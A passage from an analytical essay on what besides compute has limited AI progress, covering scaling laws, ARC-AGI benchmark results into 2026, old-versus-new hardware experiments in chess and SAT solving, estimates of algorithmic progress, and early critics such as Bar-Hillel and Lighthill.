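Both sides could have been right, because under a scaling law each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. With Besiroglu's constants and an ideal split between size and text, ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss (the part above E). Starting from Chinchilla, the first tenfold increase would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.92 and the second to 1.89. A laboratory could therefore be disappointed by a new model whose loss matched the law's prediction exactly. Loss is also an indirect measure of capability, so the same small reduction might bring a useful new skill or no change that users notice.

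Compute had also probably not risen enough to justify talk of a wall. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Time that GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and had come out 33 months later. Another hundredfold increase would need up to a million GPUs, but Elon Musk's new supercomputer in Memphis, the largest of its kind, had only 100,000. Sevilla had also spoken to people at OpenAI and Anthropic and thought their hopes had been extremely high, with some expecting a model that could already write a PhD thesis.

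OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. It was better than the company's previous general-purpose model, GPT-4o, but in competition mathematics it was well behind o3-mini, a far cheaper OpenAI model trained to reason. GPT-5, which overtook GPT-4.5 that August, mainly added training on problems with checkable answers and more inference compute for reasoning. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI had told Time that each tenfold increase in scale would need different innovations, and that good data was especially scarce in reasoning and mathematics. Checkable problems eased that shortage because a model could generate its own practice material.

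Meta's Behemoth is a less informative case. Meta announced the model, which has nearly two trillion parameters, in April 2025 while still training it. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. This is evidence that a very expensive training run can disappoint, but Meta has not published a comparison that would show whether the data, the training method or something else was at fault.

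### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. The rule might be, for instance, to fill in every enclosed shape. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%.

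According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers scaled up their base language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any system stayed at around 34%. That is a long plateau by the standards of this field, although it tracks the record across very different programs and doesn't compare one design at several sizes. Progress then came quickly:

| Date | System | Version | Score | Cost per puzzle |
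|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Best of any kind | 1 | about 34% | |
| Late 2024 | Best competition entry | 1 | 55.5% | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, less compute | 1 | 76% | $200 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, more compute | 1 | 88% | $20,000 |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | 2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | The same model with added software | 2 | 54% | $31 |
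| December 2026 | Competition winner | 2 | 91% | |

The second version, from early 2025, has harder puzzles, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

The earlier programs had lacked a way to adapt to each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) attributes the jump to 55.5% largely to programs that searched for a rule and to test-time training, in which a program briefly trains its network on the puzzle's examples before answering. o3 instead wrote out long chains of reasoning. Neither approach depended on a larger base model. Time reported that people inside OpenAI called o3's predecessor, o1-preview, "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests it was similar in scale to GPT-4.

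Once o3 could reason, more compute raised its score again. A hundredfold increase in cost halved the share of puzzles it got wrong, from 24% to 12%. The returns were logarithmic, at about six percentage points for each tenfold increase. This gain is better evidence than the jump itself that a missing complement had limited the gains from compute.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the common ingredient a refinement loop. The program proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and uses the errors to improve it. Even tiny networks can do this. One with 7 million parameters scored 45% on the first version, and another with only 76,000, trained from scratch on each puzzle, scored 20%. The larger one scored only 8% on the second version, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro, so large models did have an advantage on harder puzzles. That advantage may be temporary.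 *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the second version.

Chollet and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the remaining gap in accuracy on these puzzles was mainly a matter of engineering. The competition's winning score rose from 24% to 91% within a year, which supported their judgment. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% with a freely available language model of 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to run on four modest GPUs for twelve hours. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another reviewed their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single one. It may therefore be a mistake to look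 for a single missing ingredient here, at least for the final gains in accuracy.

### A game player without a memory

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with simple games with no stated rules or goal. A player has to experiment to learn what the buttons do and what counts as winning. The score compares how many actions a system takes with how many people need on their first try, so a model that finishes a level but takes far more actions than people gets little credit.

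The leading models did extremely badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026 and had risen to only 7.78% by July. The July score was achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games in which both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed below 1%.

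Much of the trouble was in the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness did not keep the model's earlier reasoning. The score tripled when OpenAI kept that reasoning from move to move and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so that it fits in the model's input. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had previously got past the first.

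Zeng and colleagues went further without retraining any model. Their harness had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games. That score is a little inflated, because they used the stronger model to replay any game that went badly and counted the better score.

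ARC Prize's September comparison, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the clearest measurement of how much memory mattered. It reports the next-generation model's results on hidden games at several levels of reasoning effort, using one harness that kept only the notes the model wrote and another that also kept its earlier reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
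|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

When the model kept only its notes, raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points. Letting it keep its earlier reasoning added 60 points at medium effort and cut the bill by 60%. The model already had the reasoning ability, but without its earlier reasoning it had to keep working out the same things again. More reasoning before each move could make up for part of the missing memory, and it lowered the total cost because the model then needed fewer moves.

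The model had also improved. With notes only, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, about eight times the best score in July. Better models and better software both helped, but how much of the models' improvement came from larger training runs is not public.

### Larger models and longer reasoning that did worse

On some tests, extra compute lowered scores, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. In 2021 Stephanie Lin and colleagues found that larger language models tended to be less truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. This is another example of a program improving at the wrong objective, since a model that imitates human writing more closely may also reproduce its mistakes more closely.

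Chinchilla reversed the trend, scoring 43.6% on TruthfulQA compared with Gopher's 29.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that learning the training text better was enough to produce the gain. But Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size, and if size itself hurt performance on this test, some of the gain may have come from using a smaller model. Despite its extra training text, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, though a few losses among so many subjects could be due to chance.

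Longer reasoning also lowered accuracy on some purpose-built tasks. It gives a model more chances to correct an error, but also more chances to abandon a right answer. On ordinary problems, the usual drawback is wasted computation. Chollet and colleagues mention a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, once GPT-6 Astra had its memory, raising its reasoning effort above medium brought no benefit except a slightly lower cost. Extra inference compute helps when it produces or checks something new, and a good rule for when to stop makes it more useful.

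### Scores at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, several tests that had been hard for the best models were close to their maximum. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with its earlier reasoning kept, as Faisal reports. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

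AI systems still score far below the maximum on the Remote Labor Index, which gives them real freelance projects, such as design or data work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath, scores about 21%.

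Chollet and colleagues attribute this unevenness to the conditions under which current systems can reliably automate a task, which are that the training data covers the necessary knowledge and that the task gives feedback a computer can check. A program can mark answers to FrontierMath problems, but a person has to judge whether a client is satisfied with a floor plan. The explanation fits the scores, but freelance projects also differ from mathematics in length and in the software they require. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is also hard to call a stall.

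Their paper was also too pessimistic in placing machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations "firmly within the realm of science fiction". Within the year AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a proof Faisal mentions alongside the ARC results. The organisers now plan a fourth version of the test, aimed at tasks that require new ideas.

These scores don't show how much larger pretraining, the initial training on text, improved the models, because developers changed their models' training, reasoning and software between one score and the next. The results rule out a general plateau in capability, but making the base model bigger could have helped a lot or only a little.

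### Do the companies with the most compute have the best models?

The company with the most compute does not necessarily have the best model. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February, also owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that Colossus 2 is the world's largest AI data centre. The same month, Musk said that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as International Business Times UK reported in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. Musk's companies had also owned the largest cluster two years earlier, so they had some time to use their hardware lead to build the best model.

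This is weaker evidence than it seems. A company with the largest single site may not have the most computing power in total, since its rivals can rent chips or spread their own over many sites. The size of a site also doesn't show how much compute went into Grok 4.8. Musk expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, which would suggest that some of the new capacity had not yet gone into a finished model.

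Even the ranking of the models depends on the test setup. With the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, Faisal reports scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon keep their earlier reasoning, they reach 100% and 97.5% respectively. Using the standard scores to compare the companies' returns on compute would therefore mostly measure how well each model manages with written notes.

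Comparisons within a company avoid some of these problems and support the same conclusion. In 2024 Anthropic's medium-sized Sonnet, after two updates, was more capable than its largest model, Opus, which had received none. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute. Chinchilla and Megatron-Turing came from different companies, but the size and training data of both are public, and Chinchilla was better with about two-thirds of the compute.

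The scaling formula helps explain why the order can change so easily. With Besiroglu's constants, a company with twice as much training compute as its rival would have only about 12% less avoidable loss. The poor split between model size and training text in 2020–2022 could waste several times as much compute as that advantage provides. When companies' compute budgets differ by only a few times, data, training methods and software can therefore decide which model is best. A much larger gap is harder to make up. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. To overcome a fourteenfold disadvantage in training compute, a developer would need an improvement in method about twice as valuable as the one that separated Chinchilla from a 300-billion-token model of equal quality.

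## How can the missing factor be identified?

Researchers try to find out whether compute or something else was limiting a field's progress by swapping old parts for new ones, fitting lines to historical records, studying fields where the method changed abruptly, or removing one improvement at a time. With any of these approaches, there is no single correct way to divide the credit if compute and methods are complements, because some of the progress needed both. It is usually easier to say what more compute would have added at a particular moment if nothing else had changed.

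### Old chess programs on new computers

Chess is convenient for identifying the missing factor because many old programs still run and matches produce a rating. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), an online author called hippke simulated older machines by letting Stockfish 8, a modern program, examine fewer positions. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 at modern speeds and still about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 desktop computer. On a 486 processor from 1994, it would have played at about Kasparov's level, so beating him would not have required a supercomputer with the right program.

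But nobody had that program in 1994, and it exists partly because computers got faster. Stockfish's developers test new versions by having them play old ones, which takes a lot of computing power.

The opposite experiment gives an old program a modern computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) matched Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13. Stockfish won all of the first 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was worse but not by how much. In a later run of 1,911 games, Rebel managed 18 draws and no wins, which put it about 941 points behind, at 2,689. Rebel's rating on a 1994 Pentium had been 2,415, so about 200 times as much compute gained it 274 points. That is roughly 120 points for each tenfold increase, half the historical figure of 242.

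Stockfish 13 on a modern machine was rated 1,215 points above Rebel on the Pentium, and hippke credited 23% of that gain to compute and 77% to better programs. Compute's share is much larger if the program changes first. Stockfish 8 scored 2,850 on the 486, which was slower than Rebel's Pentium, and 3,000 on the 1997 desktop, which was faster. If a modern program would have scored somewhere in that range on the Pentium, faster hardware supplied the remaining 630 to 780 points, or 52% to 64% of the total. This calculation is rough because it mixes two versions of Stockfish and several rating lists, but that mixing can't explain a change from 23% to more than half.

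*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* explains why the two directions give different results. Programmers write for the machines they expect people to use. Running a new program on an old computer shows how much better programmers have become at the old task. An old program on a new computer has the further disadvantage that nobody designed it for so much speed.

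Compute's share of the improvement also depends on the length of the interval. Over the eight years between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, typical good computers became about eight times as fast, and hippke found that this speedup closed half of the 379-point gap between the two versions. Compute's share was lower over 25 years because each doubling adds less than the one before. For Stockfish 8, a sixteenfold increase in speed added 921 points at the slowest speeds tested and 117 at the fastest.

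### The SAT-solver time leap

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran a cleaner version of the same experiment on actual old hardware in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). A SAT solver is a program that looks for true and false values that make a logical formula true. For example, "A or B, and not A" is true when A is false and B is true. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible combinations of values, so a good solver has to rule out most of them without trying them.

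One team was three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer, and the other was three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 Pentium III. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem on 200 problems and at most 512 megabytes of memory. The researchers also ran each solver on the other team's computer, which makes the experiment much more informative than a contest between the two teams.

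| Solver | Problems solved, 1999 computer | Problems solved, 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average, old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Average, new solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The four averages support a stronger conclusion, that about half of the progress required both. Compared with old solvers on the old computer, new hardware alone added 27 solved problems, new solvers alone added 41, and the two together added 138. Because the remaining gain of 70 appeared only when both changed, it can't be credited to either one alone. Hardware's share of the progress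 is 20% if the computer changes first and 70% if it changes second.

The table is more useful for identifying bottlenecks than for dividing up credit. With a computer from twenty years later, someone running Grasp in 1999 could have solved only three more problems, while someone running MapleSat19, had it existed then, could have solved 118 more.

One of the computer scientist Donald Knuth's solvers, based on a method from the early 1960s, is an even more striking case. It solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. With a preprocessor, which simplifies the formula before the search begins, it solved four on the old computer and 45 on the new one. Neither the new computer nor the preprocessor helped on its own, so anyone who tested them separately would have rejected both.

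These numbers depend on the choice of problems. The researchers picked a set that old solvers could partly handle and that would fit on the old computer. The new solvers solved nearly all 200 problems on the new computer, so a harder set might have shown a larger combined gain. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, was the weakest of the new solvers on the old computer, and the researchers suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

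### Regressions when everything rises together

Swaps are impossible when the old programs or machines no longer exist, so researchers often turn to historical records. Thompson and colleagues did this for weather forecasting, oil exploration, protein folding, chess and Go. In each field, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of compute. They found that compute explained between 49% of the variation in performance (in Go) and 94% (in three-day weather forecasts).

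"Explained" here means only that the points lie close to the line. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for compute implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. In weather forecasting, it may also include better data. The error in three-day American temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit between 1972 and 2017, while weather services were adding satellites and other instruments.

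One test compares the changes from one observation to the next to see whether performance jumped when compute did. Two unrelated quantities that both rise over time would fail this test. When Thompson and colleagues tried it, the estimated gain per tenfold increase in compute fell from 242 to 93 points in chess, and compute explained only 3% of the variation. In Go, the estimated gain fell only from 246 to 209 points, but the share of variation explained dropped from 49% to 24%. For weather, the effect was statistically significant for three-day forecasts but not for longer ones. They point out that the test is strict, because programmers may need years to make good use of a faster machine.

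The paper's main argument that compute caused the improvement comes from outside the regressions. Weather services test whether a calculation gives better forecasts when it runs for longer, and they must show a benefit before they get money for a larger computer. Deep Blue's engineers planned on gaining about 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed. This is good evidence that compute helped in those cases, but it can't show that the slope of the historical line is the effect of compute alone.

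A straight line fitted to the data can also hide a plateau. Suppose that each of eight Go programs uses ten times as much compute as the one before. The first four use an old method and are all rated 1,500. The last four use a new method and are rated 2,000, 2,300, 2,600 and 2,900. A line through all eight has a slope of 217 points per tenfold increase in compute, and compute explains 87% of the variation, even though the old method did not improve with a thousandfold increase.

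The real Go figures could easily contain such a stretch, because they begin in 1990 and include programs from before and after the introduction of random playouts in 2006. Thompson and colleagues also observe that the cost of the computers used for Go peaked twice, in 2008, when MoGo's developers moved their new method to a supercomputer, and in 2016 with AlphaGo. People bought the hardware after they had a method that could use it, so gains that began with the method appear in the regression as gains from compute.

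### Protein folding

Sometimes a field changes its method so abruptly that its history resembles an experiment. Protein folding is the best-known recent example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. A moderate-sized protein has perhaps 10^300 possible arrangements. In principle, a computer can find the shape by simulating the forces between the atoms. The company D. E. Shaw Research built a series of supercomputers called Anton, with chips designed for this calculation, and used one to simulate the folding of a dozen small proteins.

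DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating the folding. It learned from structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory over decades, and from the sequences of related proteins in different species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they are probably close together in the folded protein.

Simulating the folding of one small, fast-folding protein takes roughly 5 × 10^19 operations. This assumes that folding takes a thousandth of a second, which is 5 × 10^11 steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, and that each step needs 10,000 operations for each of 10,000 atoms. The largest figure that Thompson and colleagues give for a structure-prediction program is 1.2 × 10^22 operations, in a group that includes both versions of AlphaFold. That equals about 240 such simulations, but a trained network can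 be reused for any number of proteins. The comparison favours AlphaFold more for larger proteins, because they fold much more slowly. However, a simulation also shows how the protein folds, while AlphaFold gives only the final structure.

AlphaFold did not win by using little compute, then. In Thompson and colleagues' sample from the international competition for predicting protein structures, scores rose from 65 to 92 out of 100 while compute rose about 29,000-fold. Their regression gives a gain of 6.7 points for each tenfold increase in compute. But after reading about 200 papers, they found compute figures for only five programs, and for the first AlphaFold they had to assume four times the compute of another program. These are too few programs to separate the effect of AlphaFold's compute from that of its method and data.

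They also had results from Rosetta@home, a project that runs on tens of thousands of volunteers' computers, which kept its method fixed while using more compute. On the hardest proteins, each tenfold increase in compute added 0.3 points to a score of about 32. At that rate, reaching 92 would take 200 tenfold increases. (The written description gives the gain as 3%, apparently ten times too high, but even a gain of 3 points would mean 20 tenfold increases.) The competition's proteins varied from year to year, so the scores aren't strictly comparable and the extrapolation shouldn't be taken literally. It is still convincing evidence that more compute alone would not have brought Rosetta's method to AlphaFold's level. Further experiments would be needed to determine how much of the difference came from the network's design and how much from the biologists' data.

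### Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models

Language model researchers express improvements in method as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from published results that methods became about three times as efficient each year, for a total gain of about 22,000 from 2012 to 2023. They found that growth in compute contributed even more to performance than better methods did.

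Estimates of this kind are fragile. Ho's team assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most compute, part of the methods' effect is attributed to compute and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The estimate is too high if laboratories with better methods use less compute. One of Ho's team accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

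A simpler approach is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this and estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025, including training after the initial stage. A few unusual models can distort such a trend. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold each month, it would fall about 244 million-fold in a year.

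*Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that the chosen performance level can also change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten. An old method can reach an easy level with somewhat more compute, so the new method's gain looks modest, but the old method may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard level, or may never reach it. For example, no amount of compute would let a single-layer perceptron learn exclusive-or, so the compute-equivalent gain from adding a middle layer is infinite.

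### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or reverse one feature of a system and measure how much worse it becomes. They keep everything else the same, which avoids most of the problems with historical data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this with small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), testing features such as the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain.

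Multiplying the separate gains suggested that all the changes together should be worth 21.7 times the compute of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. When the researchers combined the changes, the gain was only 7.9 times. Improvements may overlap because they solve the same problem, so adding up the gains from separate ablations can exaggerate progress. In the solver experiment, however, the combination was worth more than the sum of its parts. Researchers can only find out which is the case by testing the combination.

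In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the swap with the ablation. They trained small models on every pairing of seven publicly documented training methods and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 operations per model, newer text gave a gain of 12.0 on a set of fairly easy tests, while newer methods gave 3.7. This supports Beren's argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever compute doesn't explain.

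Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because adding the separate effects of text and method accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores. But when they changed both together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. So the gains seem to overlap considerably, at least when measured in compute.

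They also warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text. Some changes of method help mainly by keeping a very large training run from breaking down, a benefit that researchers can't detect in a small experiment.

### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the 22,000-fold historical estimate and the single-digit gain in the ablations to the size of the experiments. In their tests, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one.

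This happens when two methods improve with compute at different rates. Suppose the avoidable loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.075) for the old method and C^(−0.1) for the new one, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal shows that the new method's compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.075/0.1), or C^0.25. Every 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the gain ten times as large. If the gain is 10 at 10^18 operations, it will be 100 at 10^22, even if nobody invents anything in between.

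Gundlach and colleagues extend their measured curves to the compute of 2023 and estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better balance of model size and text that Chinchilla introduced contributes 3.7, and everything else they included contributes only 2.6. With 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that they expect from a decade of Moore's law.

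A statistical estimate can show steady algorithmic progress when only compute is changing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical world that switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, the usual method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though nobody had improved them. Progress would look exponential relative to an LSTM but would be zero relative to the 2018 transformers. Both results are correct, so an estimate of algorithmic progress needs to include the older method and the amount of compute used for the comparison.

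Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates how much this matters, using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, which were higher. With compute growing as it actually did from 2017 to 2025, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient. If compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, the same innovations would have made them 155 times as efficient.

The growth of the transformer's advantage is better established than its size in 2023. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve about 100,000-fold beyond the data. Gundlach's team acknowledges that better tuning might have improved how LSTMs scale. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.

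Small experiments can also lead researchers to reject a good idea. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models were large enough for memory to be a constraint. In Josephson's own test, on a model with about 165 million parameters, it did not improve training efficiency, so a laboratory limited to models of that size would have had good evidence for ignoring it.

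## Who saw these limits in advance?

Several people correctly named what AI was missing decades before anyone could supply it, but very few could tell how long that would take. We can judge each prediction by whether the author named the missing complement, gave a sign that other people could check, and got the timing right.

### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952 and soon became the field's best-known critic. His *Machine Translation* (1953) said that accurate translation without human help would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that could learn, or a combination of the two. This was a good guess. The language model Chinchilla learned all 70 billion of its parameters, which take up about 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

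Bar-Hillel made his famous argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the second meaning at once because they know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing tool. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a program could settle such cases by looking at enough neighbouring words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already knows about boxes and pens.

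Colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine that knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people can derive endless further facts from the ones they know. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine.

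Bar-Hillel identified what was missing besides computing power, and his sentence was an excellent test because anyone could try it on a new program. Today's language models pass it, so he was wrong that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning. He also predicted, without giving a date, that no program would do so in the foreseeable future, and that held for several decades.

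He also explained why faster computers would not help. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), he supposed that a hundred scientists want to read a page of Russian. A human translation costs £2 and takes each of them six minutes to read. A machine translation also costs £2, but is so clumsy that each scientist needs twelve minutes to read it. If an hour of a scientist's time is worth £1, the human translation costs £12 in total and the machine translation £22. A new computer that is six times as fast and half as expensive would save only £1 of the £10 difference.

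In the same article he dismissed the use of learning machines for translation as premature at best. That was fair in 1962, but nine years earlier he had named learning as one of two routes, and it was the one that eventually worked.

### Dreyfus's different kind of computer

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued more broadly in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that digital programs leave out three human ways of handling information: keeping things in the back of one's mind, telling what is essential from what is accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and thought two could be programmed without these abilities. He thought the other two would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only known example.

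Dreyfus was partly right about the method, since neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain, but he was wrong to doubt that ordinary digital chips could run it. He gave no date, and it is hard to say what result would have proved him wrong.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe none could exist. Papert especially scorned Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess, and chess programs later proved Papert right. Bar-Hillel's phrase about imaginable programs has the same weakness as Dreyfus's argument.

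### The Lighthill report and its critics

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for his opinion of AI. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, he concluded that their main mistake was underestimating the combinatorial explosion. The council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

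If a theorem-proving program can use any of n facts at each of r steps, it has n^r sequences to try, or 10 billion with ten facts and ten steps. Doubling the number of facts multiplies that by 2^10, or 1,024, which cancels out a thousandfold increase in speed. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving this explosion in the number of sequences was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He thought programs succeeded only when people had put in a lot of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem. Feigenbaum's expert systems relied on much the same idea.

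Lighthill was right that it was unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the 20th century. Respected scientists had wrongly predicted, in letters to him, that a general intelligence with human-scale knowledge would be possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000.

He did worse on narrow tasks, where he mistook the limits of the methods he had seen for limits of the tasks themselves. He called recognising handwritten characters completely out of reach, but Bell Labs had a network reading handwritten digits by 1989. He also thought programs could learn words from more and more speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. By 1992 Sphinx II, which had learned from recordings of many speakers, could recognise thousands of words.

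The replies to Lighthill were more about what the combinatorial explosion proved than about defending the old forecasts. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy pointed out that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were by definition devices for reducing it. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, objected that nobody could yet know how far or how soon heuristics would overcome it. This was a sound objection to Lighthill's confidence, but it gave no reason to expect quick progress.

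Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program that could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in ordinary English, served as a test of the two views. Lighthill noted that a large computer was only just powerful enough for a slow conversation about this tiny world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any much wider version. Sutherland thought the field was advancing rapidly. According to Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the impressive conversation and that the program was never reliable, even when discussing only blocks.

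British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after Lighthill's report, so the report may have caused some of the slow progress in Britain that it forecast. Researchers in Edinburgh had been asking for an American PDP-10 computer. Donald Michie, who founded the Edinburgh group, explained that they wanted it mainly because it could run the software that American laboratories shared, so the request was only partly about computing power.

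### Two warnings during the boom in expert systems

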